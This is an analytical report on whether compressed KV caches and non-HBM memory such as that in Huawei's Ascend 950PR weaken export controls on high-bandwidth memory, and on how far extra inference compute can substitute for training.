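For each earlier token, a model stores keys, which it uses to judge how relevant the token is, and values, which hold the information it takes from the token. A common design uses 4,096 bytes per token in each layer to store them. DeepSeek calculates that V4 needs about 2% as much memory for keys and values as this design at a context of a million tokens, and that V4-Pro needs 10% as much as its predecessor, V3.2. Part of the saving comes from using one vector as both key and value. This halves the memory needed, according to vLLM, an open-source project for running models. The larger part comes from merging the entries of neighbouring tokens, 4 at a time in some layers and 128 at a time in others.

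*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model DeepSeek released in September that reduces the cache further by having layers share caches. Only four of its 40 layers store a long-term cache of their own. Three of these merge every two tokens into one entry and the fourth keeps one entry per token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 288 bytes for its contents, in a four-bit format, and 68 bytes for an index key that helps the model find it. The cache therefore grows by 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as in V4-Flash and 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek's first model. Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens in more detail, which takes a few megabytes per user however long the conversation is.

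The model also saves bandwidth through sparse attention. To generate each token, it scores the index keys and then reads only the 512 most relevant entries in each layer. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, it stores 89 MB but reads only about 30 MB per new token, over half of which is index keys. MiniMax uses its own form of sparse attention. According to NVIDIA's *Deploy Long-Context Reasoning and Agentic Workflows with MiniMax M3*, M3 decodes 15 times as fast as M2 at a million tokens.

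It is hard to tell how much these methods reduce a model's quality. DeepSeek calls the loss from the four-bit cache marginal. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, the base version of V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 with a quarter of the cache, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. But V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many weights as V4-Flash and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, which could easily hide a loss from compression. DeepSeek also warns that the model may select the wrong entries in situations DeepSeek hasn't tested.

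### Moving data out of fast memory

V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion weights in lookup tables, a component called Engram. The software uses the last two, three and four tokens to calculate which table entries to read, and passes those entries to the model. The tables take up 196 GB, more than the memory of a 950PR, but each token needs only about 12 KB from them. One ordinary DDR5 server module has enough bandwidth to supply that for about four million tokens a second, although holding the tables would take four modules.

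The software can also start fetching from the lookup tables early and hide the delay because, unlike the choice of experts, the positions in the tables depend only on the text. When DeepSeek serves users, it keeps the tables in the host server's memory, a kind of memory China can make itself.

KV caches can also be stored outside HBM. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of M4's technical report, describes a system that keeps the full cache on solid-state drives and loads only selected blocks into HBM before they are needed. Sparse attention makes this practical. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that only about 0.2% of the data enters M4's calculations.

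Compression also makes flash last longer. In the earlier example, a chip processing 10,000 tokens a second would wear out a 512 GB stack of ordinary flash in 11 days by writing caches to it. If the cache took up only 890 bytes per token, the same stack would last more than five years.

### One long conversation before and after compression

Suppose a 950PR, with 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, runs the 70-billion-weight model from earlier sections, and every user has a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The original cache takes 164 KB per token. Now suppose the developer had designed the model with a cache like V4.1-Flash's. The table shows the effect of each change. The figures for sparse attention on the original cache are for the best case, in which reading the cache takes no time.

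| | Cache per user | Tokens per second, one user | Users that fit | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cache | 16.4 GB | 18.5 | 3 | 40 |
| Original cache with sparse attention | 16.4 GB | up to 22.9 | 3 | up to 69 |
| Compressed cache, all of it read | 0.089 GB | 22.8 | 651 | 5,100 (313 users) |
| Compressed cache with sparse attention | 0.089 GB | 22.8 | 651 | 6,300 (313 users) |

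Compression speeds up generation for a single user by only 23%, because the chip still has to read 70 GB of weights for every token. Total output rises more than 150-fold, almost entirely because more users fit in memory. Saving bandwidth without saving capacity would raise total output far less, because the chip would still have room for only three users.

Compressing the cache also removes most of the advantage of faster memory when there are enough users. With the original cache, the 950DT would generate about 118 tokens a second in total, 2.9 times as many as the 950PR. With the compressed cache and 313 users, it would generate about 7,100 tokens a second, only 1.1 times as many as the 950PR, because its processor would limit its speed. For a single user, the 950DT would still be about 2.5 times as fast.

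Cache compression makes large memory less valuable. In the earlier comparison of rollouts, Qualcomm's AI200 produced more than the B300 because it had room for more caches. With compressed caches, both chips would have room for thousands, and the AI200 would lose that advantage. Mixtures of experts make the weights larger, which restores some of the advantage.

### Savings in training

Most of these methods help much less in pretraining than in inference. DeepSeek introduces four-bit expert weights only after pretraining, and even then the optimizer keeps a four-byte copy of each weight, so training still needs roughly 12 to 16 bytes per weight. Mixtures of experts increase the total memory needed, because the optimizer stores data for every weight, including those a given token doesn't use. Compressing the cache of conversations doesn't help either, because pretraining has no long-lived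 cache.

Reinforcement learning benefits more because of its rollouts, which DeepSeek generates with the four-bit weights and speculative decoding. In nearly all of its reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also no longer waits for the slowest rollouts. When enough rollouts have finished, the software pauses the rest, updates the model, and continues the paused ones from their saved caches. This makes slow memory more tolerable. DeepSeek limits how much of the training data comes from older versions of the model and ignores tokens that are too out of date.

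Offloading helps less during rollouts, when DeepSeek keeps the Engram tables in GPU memory, partly because host memory could otherwise run out. A memory saving that works in a public service may therefore not carry over to training.

### Who gains from the savings

In absolute terms, the savings help China. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has published the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips. Caixin's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that the system already handles large-scale user traffic, with response times and costs among the best in the world. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, V4.1-Flash scored 74.2%, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 5. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 31.2%, up from 7% for V4-Flash but below the 51.8% for Opus 5.

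DeepSeek publishes its models and methods, however, so others can use them too. Shan and colleagues describe V4 as partly designed for Huawei's chips, yet it ran on Nvidia's chips on the day of release. Nvidia's GB300 was the fastest system they measured, and it produced a million output tokens for about 16 cents when each user received 50 tokens a second. Software improvements alone raised the output per megawatt of Nvidia's B200 about 1.7-fold between late April and early June 2026. AMD's MI355X barely worked with V4 at first, but its output rose more than 100-fold in its first month, partly from switching the experts to four-bit weights. If anything, the exchange of methods probably favours American companies, since the leading ones publish much less about their own models.

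Developers also use the memory they save to build larger models. DeepSeek cut the cache of V4.1-Flash to a quarter of V4-Flash's but nearly doubled the number of weights, from 284 billion to 552 billion, not counting the lookup tables. At half a byte each, the extra weights take up 134 GB. The smaller cache offsets this only once one copy of the model holds about 50 million tokens of conversation, for example 500 users with 100,000 tokens each. MiniMax went from 428 billion weights in M3 to 2.74 trillion in M4. Total demand for memory from developers competing at the frontier may therefore not fall.

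This supports the view that software savings leave the gap between countries largely unchanged. The main exception is a saving that lets the restricted party do a job with memory it can get. Nvidia's customers, who already had HBM, gain speed or lower costs from such a saving, while a Chinese operator can now use chips that were previously too slow or too small for the job. In the example above, cache compression cut the advantage of the 950DT's memory from 2.9 times to 1.1 times. With this compression, an export control that denied the operator the faster memory would reduce its total output by little more than a tenth.

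The operator would still be well behind Nvidia's customers. A B300 would generate about nine times as many tokens as a 950PR with the original cache, and five times as many with the compressed cache and 313 users on each chip. The B300 could extend that lead by serving more users, because its processor is 6.75 times as fast at four-bit arithmetic. Once memory no longer limits a job's speed, the gap depends on the difference between processors, which HBM controls do not maintain.

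MiniMax's results for M4 fit this pattern. The company ran the model on the 950DT, whose HBM has half the capacity and bandwidth of the GB300's, and reported 1,589 tokens a second per chip when each user received 100 tokens a second. *MiniMax M4 출시* notes that M4 falls behind V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 running on the GB300 once each user gets more than about 130 tokens a second. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, but it suggests that software can make up for slower memory only up to a certain speed.

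MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, claimed a 55-fold gain in overall efficiency in two months but still named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building M4, according to Chi and Xu in the Chinese state-run Global Times. He gave M4 a score of 50 out of 100. The model scored 33.0 on FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a coding benchmark, compared with 48.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### Falling prices and algorithmic progress

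Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The drop was faster on one PhD-level science test, where the price of answering with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

When prices fall 13-fold a year, about five months of decline offsets a substitution penalty of 3. If prices keep falling at that rate and another country can use the same improvements, such a penalty does little to delay that country's access to a particular capability. The penalty is more useful for preserving a lead, because costs also fall for the leading country's own companies.

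These prices also reflect better chips, better training data, smaller models and competition between sellers, so they don't isolate the effect of memory savings. For example, the base version of V4.1-Flash has about a third as many weights as V4-Pro's, again leaving out the lookup tables, yet it scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning (74.1 against 73.5). It therefore needed far less memory to match V4-Pro's score, but DeepSeek credits much of the improvement to better training data, so memory-saving methods may not be the main cause. Having fewer weights still seems to reduce factual recall. On SimpleQA, which tests it, V4.1-Flash scored 42.3 against V4-Pro's 55.2.

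Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan nevertheless calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's evidence concerns training and doesn't separate memory from computation, though the two can move in opposite directions. For example, a mixture of experts needs less computation to reach a given level of performance, but usually more memory, because it has to hold all its experts.

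## Huawei's 2026 chips as a test of substitution

Huawei's Ascend 950PR (128 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s) and 950DT (up to 144 GB at 4 TB/s) use the same processor. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR's memory isn't HBM, then Huawei, which is short of HBM, is already replacing it on a large scale, and its output and prices give some idea of what the substitution costs.

### The two products

The 950's processor consists of two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 each in the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because smaller dies contain fewer defects, which matters more now that Huawei depends on SMIC to make them. A smaller processor also needs less bandwidth. On two-byte numbers, the 910C does about 0.8 PFLOPS with 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so it breaks even at 250 operations per byte. The 950PR does 0.5 PFLOPS with half the bandwidth, 1.6 TB/s,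 so its break-even point is only a quarter higher, at about 313.

Customers may get less than the 950PR's headline figures of 128 GB of memory and 2 PFLOPS in four-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware lists the Atlas 350, a card built around the chip, with 112 GB and 1.56 PFLOPS.

The 950DT also comes in a 96 GB version with the same bandwidth. Both versions have four HBM stacks, so Epoch AI infers that the smaller one has eight layers of memory per stack instead of twelve. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs made in 2026 to be the 96 GB version, because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce the shorter stacks.

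This makes a large difference to some jobs. One example is serving the model with 70 billion one-byte weights and an uncompressed KV cache to users with conversations of 100,000 tokens. A 144 GB 950DT has room for four of these users and generates about 118 tokens a second in total. A 96 GB one has room for only one user and generates about 46, barely more than the 40 that a 950PR generates for three users. The 96 GB chip's one user still gets answers over three times as fast as each of the 950PR's users.

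A prefill chip's usefulness depends on how much prefill a service needs. With a compressed cache and plenty of users, the processor limits both stages, and either chip can handle about 7,100 tokens a second with this model. An operator then needs as many 950PRs per 950DT as there are new prompt tokens per answer token. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply 2.3 times as many 950PRs as 950DTs, so a service that reads long documents and writes short answers could use all the 950PRs. A reasoning model that writes far more than it reads would need mostly decode chips.

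### What memory the 950PR has

Huawei says the 950PR uses HBM. Xu announced that all the chips on Huawei's roadmap would have high-bandwidth memory designed by Huawei (Fortune, 2025). The company calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0, but according to Reuters, it has not explained where or how either is made.

Epoch AI thinks HiBL 1.0 is closer to LPDDR, for three reasons. The 910C has the same memory capacity and twice the bandwidth, so the 950PR's memory is slow for HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules seem too far from the processor dies to be HBM. And Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but a lot of LPDDR.

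The 950PR's ratio of bandwidth to capacity is consistent with this, at 12.5 GB/s for each gigabyte of memory. The ratio is about 10 for Qualcomm's AI200 with LPDDR, about 19 for Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 with GDDR7, and 25 for the 910C with HBM. However, a slow custom memory could have the same ratio as the 950PR, and Epoch AI says CXMT may have designed a nonstandard hybrid for Huawei.

A teardown would probably settle the question. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* describes a teardown of the older 910C, which found a processor die from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Nobody seems to have published one for the 950PR, so Epoch AI's view remains a well-supported inference. Its weakest evidence is the photograph, because nobody has confirmed that it shows the real chip.

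### Epoch AI's estimate of production

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. Its median is 1.5 million Ascend chips:

- 750,000 950PRs, a figure from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans. CXMT made enough LPDDR to supply them.
- 430,000 910Cs, using stockpiled foreign HBM.
- 320,000 950DTs, of which 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use smuggled HBM.

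The stockpile calculation starts with 13 million stacks, of which Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80%, or 10.4 million. A 910C needs eight stacks, but Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of chips fail during packaging, so each working chip uses up ten. Huawei's earlier production of 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 smaller 910Bs would have used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 to that because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025.

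Huawei's total output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By this measure, Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% if Huawei's is at the top of its uncertainty range and Nvidia's is at the bottom.

### Three measures of the non-HBM share

How much of Huawei's output avoids HBM depends on what one counts. Each 950 is worth about 0.51 H100-equivalents and each 910C about 0.81. Multiplying these figures and each chip's bandwidth by the number of chips gives:

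| Chip | Units | Computing power, H100-equivalents | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.20 million TB/s |
| 910C | 430,000 | 350,000 | 1.38 million TB/s |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 160,000 | 1.28 million TB/s |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 890,000 | 3.86 million TB/s |
| **950PR's share** | **50%** | **43%** | **31%** |

The share of chips matters if a control is meant to limit how many AI chips China makes. By this measure the HBM restriction is half as effective, since Huawei can make twice as many chips as its HBM supply would allow. But counting chips gives a 950PR the same weight as a 950DT.

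Computing power is the better measure for prefill and most pretraining work. The 950PRs raise Huawei's total by about 74%, from 510,000 H100-equivalents to 890,000. The gain in pretraining performance is smaller because the 950PR's memory is slower.

Bandwidth matters most for decode and for generating rollouts, and the 950PRs add 45% to the bandwidth of Huawei's other chips. If Huawei had enough HBM to build all 750,000 950PRs as 950DTs, its total bandwidth would be 5.66 million TB/s instead of 3.86 million. The shortage therefore reduces the total bandwidth Huawei gets from the same processors by about a third, but doesn't reduce their peak computing power.

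The inputs are uncertain. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned about 600,000 910Cs for 2026, well above Epoch AI's figure of 430,000. An article reposted on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, gives a goal of only about 100,000 950DTs. Estimates of Chinese HBM vary even more. AI Frontiers expected enough in 2026 for about 600,000 chips with eight stacks each. SemiAnalysis, according to The Decoder, projected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 such chips. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it is based on unusual revenue at two distributors.

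The next table shows the 950PR's share recalculated with different inputs. The AI Frontiers row is based on the generous assumption that Huawei gets all the Chinese HBM and uses it to make 600,000 950DTs.

| Assumption | Chips | Computing power | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's medians | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 950DTs | 52% | 41% | 34% |
| AI Frontiers' estimate of Chinese HBM | 40% | 35% | 23% |
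| No foreign HBM at all | 76% | 76% | 56% |
| The 950PR's memory is really HBM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shares hardly change with Huawei's mix of its two HBM chips, but they change much more with the supply of foreign HBM, which goes into about two-thirds of those chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. SemiAnalysis had expected it to run out a year earlier. If it did, the row without foreign HBM may already be more accurate. The shares also depend on Epoch AI being right about the 950PR's memory. If Huawei's description is accurate instead, the chip is evidence that China can make slow HBM in volume, but it is little evidence about substitution.

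### What buyers pay for HBM

Prices are separate evidence of how well other memory replaces HBM. In September 2026 Reuters reported the prices of all three chips, citing unnamed sources. The 950DT cost over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), far above the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed. The 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan in January to over 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to over 110,000.

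The 950DT thus costs about three times as much as the 950PR, although the processor is the same. The difference presumably reflects the cost of HBM and buyers' willingness to pay for a chip that can do more. Dividing each price by what the chip provides gives:

| Chip | Price in yuan | Yuan per GB/s of bandwidth | Yuan per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 80,000 | 50 | 160,000 |
| 910C | 110,000 | 34 | 140,000 |
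| 950DT | 250,000 | 63 | 490,000 |

On jobs limited by bandwidth, the 950PR has a substitution penalty of about 1.5 against the 910C and about 0.8 against the 950DT, so the 950PR, which has no HBM, is a cheaper source of bandwidth than the 950DT. Once the stockpile used to make the 910C is gone, a Chinese buyer who cares only about total output may do better with 950PRs even for decode. The calculation leaves out electricity and networking, which would favour the 950DT because matching its bandwidth takes two and a half 950PRs.

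The penalty is low partly because the controls have made HBM so expensive in China. Nvidia's customers don't face those prices. If a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the 950PR costs about 1.5 times as much as the B300 per unit of bandwidth and twice as much per four-bit operation. Switching to other memory reduces what Huawei's customers lose from the HBM restriction, but they still pay more than their American rivals.

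Black-market prices also suggest that HBM is still valuable. In Stan (2026), *HBM smuggling*, a chip broker in Shenzhen puts the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, Samsung and SK Hynix raised their regular HBM3E prices by nearly 20%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Plan ~20% HBM3E Price Hike for 2026* (2025). Most of the increase in Shenzhen therefore seems specific to China. The $4,000 figure comes from one anonymous broker, though it is consistent with the large premium that Reuters' sources describe.

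If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000 on the black market. They would give the processor 2.4 TB/s more bandwidth than a 950PR. One and a half extra 950PRs would add the same bandwidth for about $18,000, so $4,000 per stack may be close to the most a buyer would pay if they cared only about total bandwidth. Buyers who want fast answers for each user, or who are training models, have reason to pay more.

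A high price shows that HBM is scarce and useful, but not that nothing can replace it. If nothing could, Huawei would presumably be saving the 750,000 processors used in its 950PRs until it could get HBM. LPDDR is probably not as good, though, because few people would pay $4,000 for a stack of HBM if it were.

### Huawei's next chips and Chinese HBM

Huawei still plans to use HBM for decode and training. According to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), in September 2026 Huawei split its next generation, the Ascend 960, into two products and moved the training version, the 960DT, forward by three quarters. Peddie adds that Huawei admitted supply cannot keep up. The 960DT is due in early 2027 with 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s (ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026)). Its bandwidth is six times the 950PR's and higher than the B300's.

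Stan, citing a report in The Information, writes that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Both memory makers say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Smugglers exploit a gap in the US rule, but nobody has published reliable figures for how much HBM they smuggle.

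The 960DT will also need more HBM per chip, 288 GB compared with 96 GB for the 950DT. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to go into 240,000 950DTs, and the same amount of HBM would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs.

Huawei's plans for prefill are less clear. Epoch AI saw no sign in the memory specifications on Huawei's earlier roadmap, which ran to 2029, that the company would use non-HBM memory again. The newer roadmap includes a 960PR, whose four-bit performance is twice what observers expected (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*). Another PR chip would be consistent with Huawei continuing to use cheap memory for prefill and HBM for everything else, but the name alone doesn't establish what memory the chip uses.

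Chinese HBM production is still at an early stage. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that production was still planned. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reported in December that limited production was under way, but no stronger source seems to have confirmed this. The reports are compatible if the earlier output was mostly samples. In that case, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 looks high, unless many of those chips use older HBM3.

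Huawei is also designing its own HBM. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei will present a custom design at a conference in February 2027. The design has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as standard HBM4. A conference paper on the design doesn't mean that a factory can make it in volume.

### Projections to 2028

Epoch AI also projected what Huawei could make if it used only Chinese HBM. It used SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It also assumed that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Under these assumptions, Huawei's output would rise to just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's.

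Two things explain the gap. Nvidia gets more HBM, and its chips do more computing for each gigabyte of it.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia in 2026, and enough processors to go with it, Nvidia's lead in computing power would shrink from nearly 200-fold to 2.7-fold. The same change in 2028 would shrink the lead from about 100-fold to 9-fold. HBM supply therefore explains less of the gap over time and processor performance explains more, because SMIC can't pack transistors nearly as densely as TSMC. By 2028, controls on chipmaking equipment may do about as much as HBM controls to keep Huawei behind.

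Smuggling would change the absolute figures more than the ranking. Epoch AI calculated that if China smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it produced, Huawei's 2028 output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. It considers that much smuggling implausible because the HBM would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. At the Shenzhen broker's price, the same amount would cost roughly $300 billion or more.

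The projections could be wrong in either direction. They depend on how much memory Nvidia's Rubin Ultra has, and reports range from 192 GB to 1 TB per chip. Epoch AI also assumes that HBM will remain Huawei's main bottleneck until 2028. If packaging or processors run short first, Huawei will make fewer chips than projected.

The projections count only chips with HBM. Including chips without it would add a lot to Huawei's output but barely change the comparison with Nvidia. In 2026 the 950PRs provide about three times as much computing power as the chips with Chinese HBM. If Huawei made another 750,000 chips without HBM in 2028, with processors twice as fast as the 950's, they would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's projected output would rise by over three-quarters, to around 1.7 million H100-equivalents, still less than 2% of Nvidia's.

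Huawei could make more than 750,000 of its 950PR chips, but each one needs a processor from SMIC, whose capacity is also limited. It takes more 950PRs than 950DTs to supply the same memory bandwidth, so a fleet of 950PRs also relies more on the links between chips. Huawei plans systems of up to 8,192 chips, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best on large systems. But the 2 TB/s of link bandwidth that Huawei advertises per chip is probably the total for both directions, and distant chips in such a system have to share connections that can become congested. Splitting a model across many slow-memory chips would therefore work best among chips that are close together.

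## What abundant inference does to control over frontier AI

Huawei's 950PR suggests that a country short of HBM can still make inference hardware in large numbers. Suppose China could run models on a far larger scale than its HBM supply alone would allow. What the United States loses would then depend on how China uses the extra inference. China could deploy existing models more widely, use more computation on each question instead of training a larger model, generate data to train the next model, or run AI agents that do AI research.

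### Wider deployment

Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has hardware for. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run millions of copies of it. The copies can run in different places. Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that this suits China, where many companies stockpiled chips in 2023 and later gave up on building their own models. Some of the "10,000-GPU clusters" they left behind are really groups of chips in different locations, which are poor for training a frontier model but adequate for running one.

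People would use the extra capacity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Even so, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

By the estimates in the previous section, the 950PRs add 74% to the computing power of Huawei's other 2026 chips but only 45% to their memory bandwidth. The gain in deployment is probably between these two figures, close to 74% for services that do mostly prefill and lower for those that do mostly decode.

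Running more copies of a model doesn't make it better at a problem it can't solve. Wider deployment therefore does little to help a developer catch up with the frontier, except by earning money for its next model. But wider deployment matters a great deal to a government that wants to limit how much work AI does for a rival's economy or armed forces.

### Longer thinking in place of a larger model

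A model can use more inference on one question by writing a longer chain of thought, or by making many attempts and choosing among them. In *Trading off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Their rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats, is that each technique can cut one about tenfold if the developer increases the other somewhat more than tenfold. For AlphaCode, a programming model that generates many candidate solutions, cutting training compute tenfold took about 30 times as much inference.

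Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of techniques to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, because many techniques work in similar ways. They made an exception for tasks where a computer can check the answer with little computation, such as formal proofs. For such tasks, a millionfold increase in inference might replace a thousandfold increase in training, but they expected few economically important tasks to be like this.

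Later estimates are similar. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in inference is worth a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining, and notes that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared public results on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. To score 70%, one group of models needed about 1.6 million output tokens, while models with ten times as much training needed about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but the two token counts differ only about 14-fold.

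The difference in computation is probably smaller than 14-fold, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and needs less computation per token. If developers split extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more text, ten times the training compute gives a model about 3.2 times as large. Generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would then take about 4.5 times as much computation.

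Extra inference can substitute for training only up to a point. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training scored higher at every token budget, and every group of models eventually stopped improving as the budget grew. The value of extra thinking also varied by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained with about nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra thinking as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller one gained more.

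The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in hacking tasks in *More compute, more capability*. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. In one simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical test, tokens beyond the usual budget gave no improvement.

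AISI also found that newer models gained more from large inference budgets than older ones did, so older models fell further behind as the budget grew. This suggests that inference is not a good replacement for training, since older models should otherwise have caught up.

Longer thinking is almost entirely decode, so it benefits from HBM more than most uses of inference do. A single chain of thought can take about five times as long on a 950PR as on Nvidia's B300. Slow memory is better suited to many separate attempts, because a chip can generate them together.

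A country can't use the same chips for both longer thinking and wider deployment. Ord points out that if each answer takes 100 times as much inference, the same hardware can handle only 1% as many tasks. A developer whose models need 14 times as many tokens per question also has a much bigger problem than its memory, since the 950PR in the previous section cost only about 1.5 times as much per unit of bandwidth as the 910C with HBM.

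### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows what inference can do at very large scale. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents in early September 2026. The agents could run code and exchange messages within their group. Later, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them.

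A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), a software developer, calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes work alone would cost $6.5 million at the same prices.

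Generating this much text would not have required many chips without HBM. The agents produced about 410,000 tokens a second on average. With a compressed cache, a 950PR can generate about 6,300 tokens a second from the 70-billion-weight model, so about 65 of them could match that rate. Each agent would be slower, and about 20,000 agents would have to work at once to finish in 88 hours. OpenAI's model is probably much larger, and this calculation leaves out the text the agents had to read. But even 100 times as many chips, or 6,500, would be less than 1% of the 950PRs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

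A Chinese developer would have found the model harder to match than the hardware. OpenAI used an internal model that it had been training since 28 August and calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Partway through, it switched the agents to a further-trained version. OpenAI didn't report how far GPT-6 Astra would have got with the same number of tokens, so it's unclear how much of the result came from the model and how much from the inference.

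There is some evidence that weaker models can make substantial progress on such problems with expert help. According to Willison, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked on related problems for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol, before a breakthrough in August. OpenAI recognises that they were first to solve one version of a closely related problem, the Euler equations. Their expertise made up for some of what the models lacked, which extra inference alone might not have done. Proofs also suit inference unusually well because a computer can check them. The Navier–Stokes result is good evidence that inference multiplies what a frontier model can do, but it doesn't show that inference replaces training.

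### Generated data and distillation

Inference can also improve the next model. In the method Ord describes, a developer lets the current model think at length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long thinking, and then repeats both steps with the new model.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. A search program called the model thousands of times to look ahead, and played much better than the model's own first guesses. The next version of the model learned to imitate that play. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without the search, the final model's rating was 3,055. The repeated training had therefore produced a strong player, but most of its advantage over the best humans still came from inference during the game.

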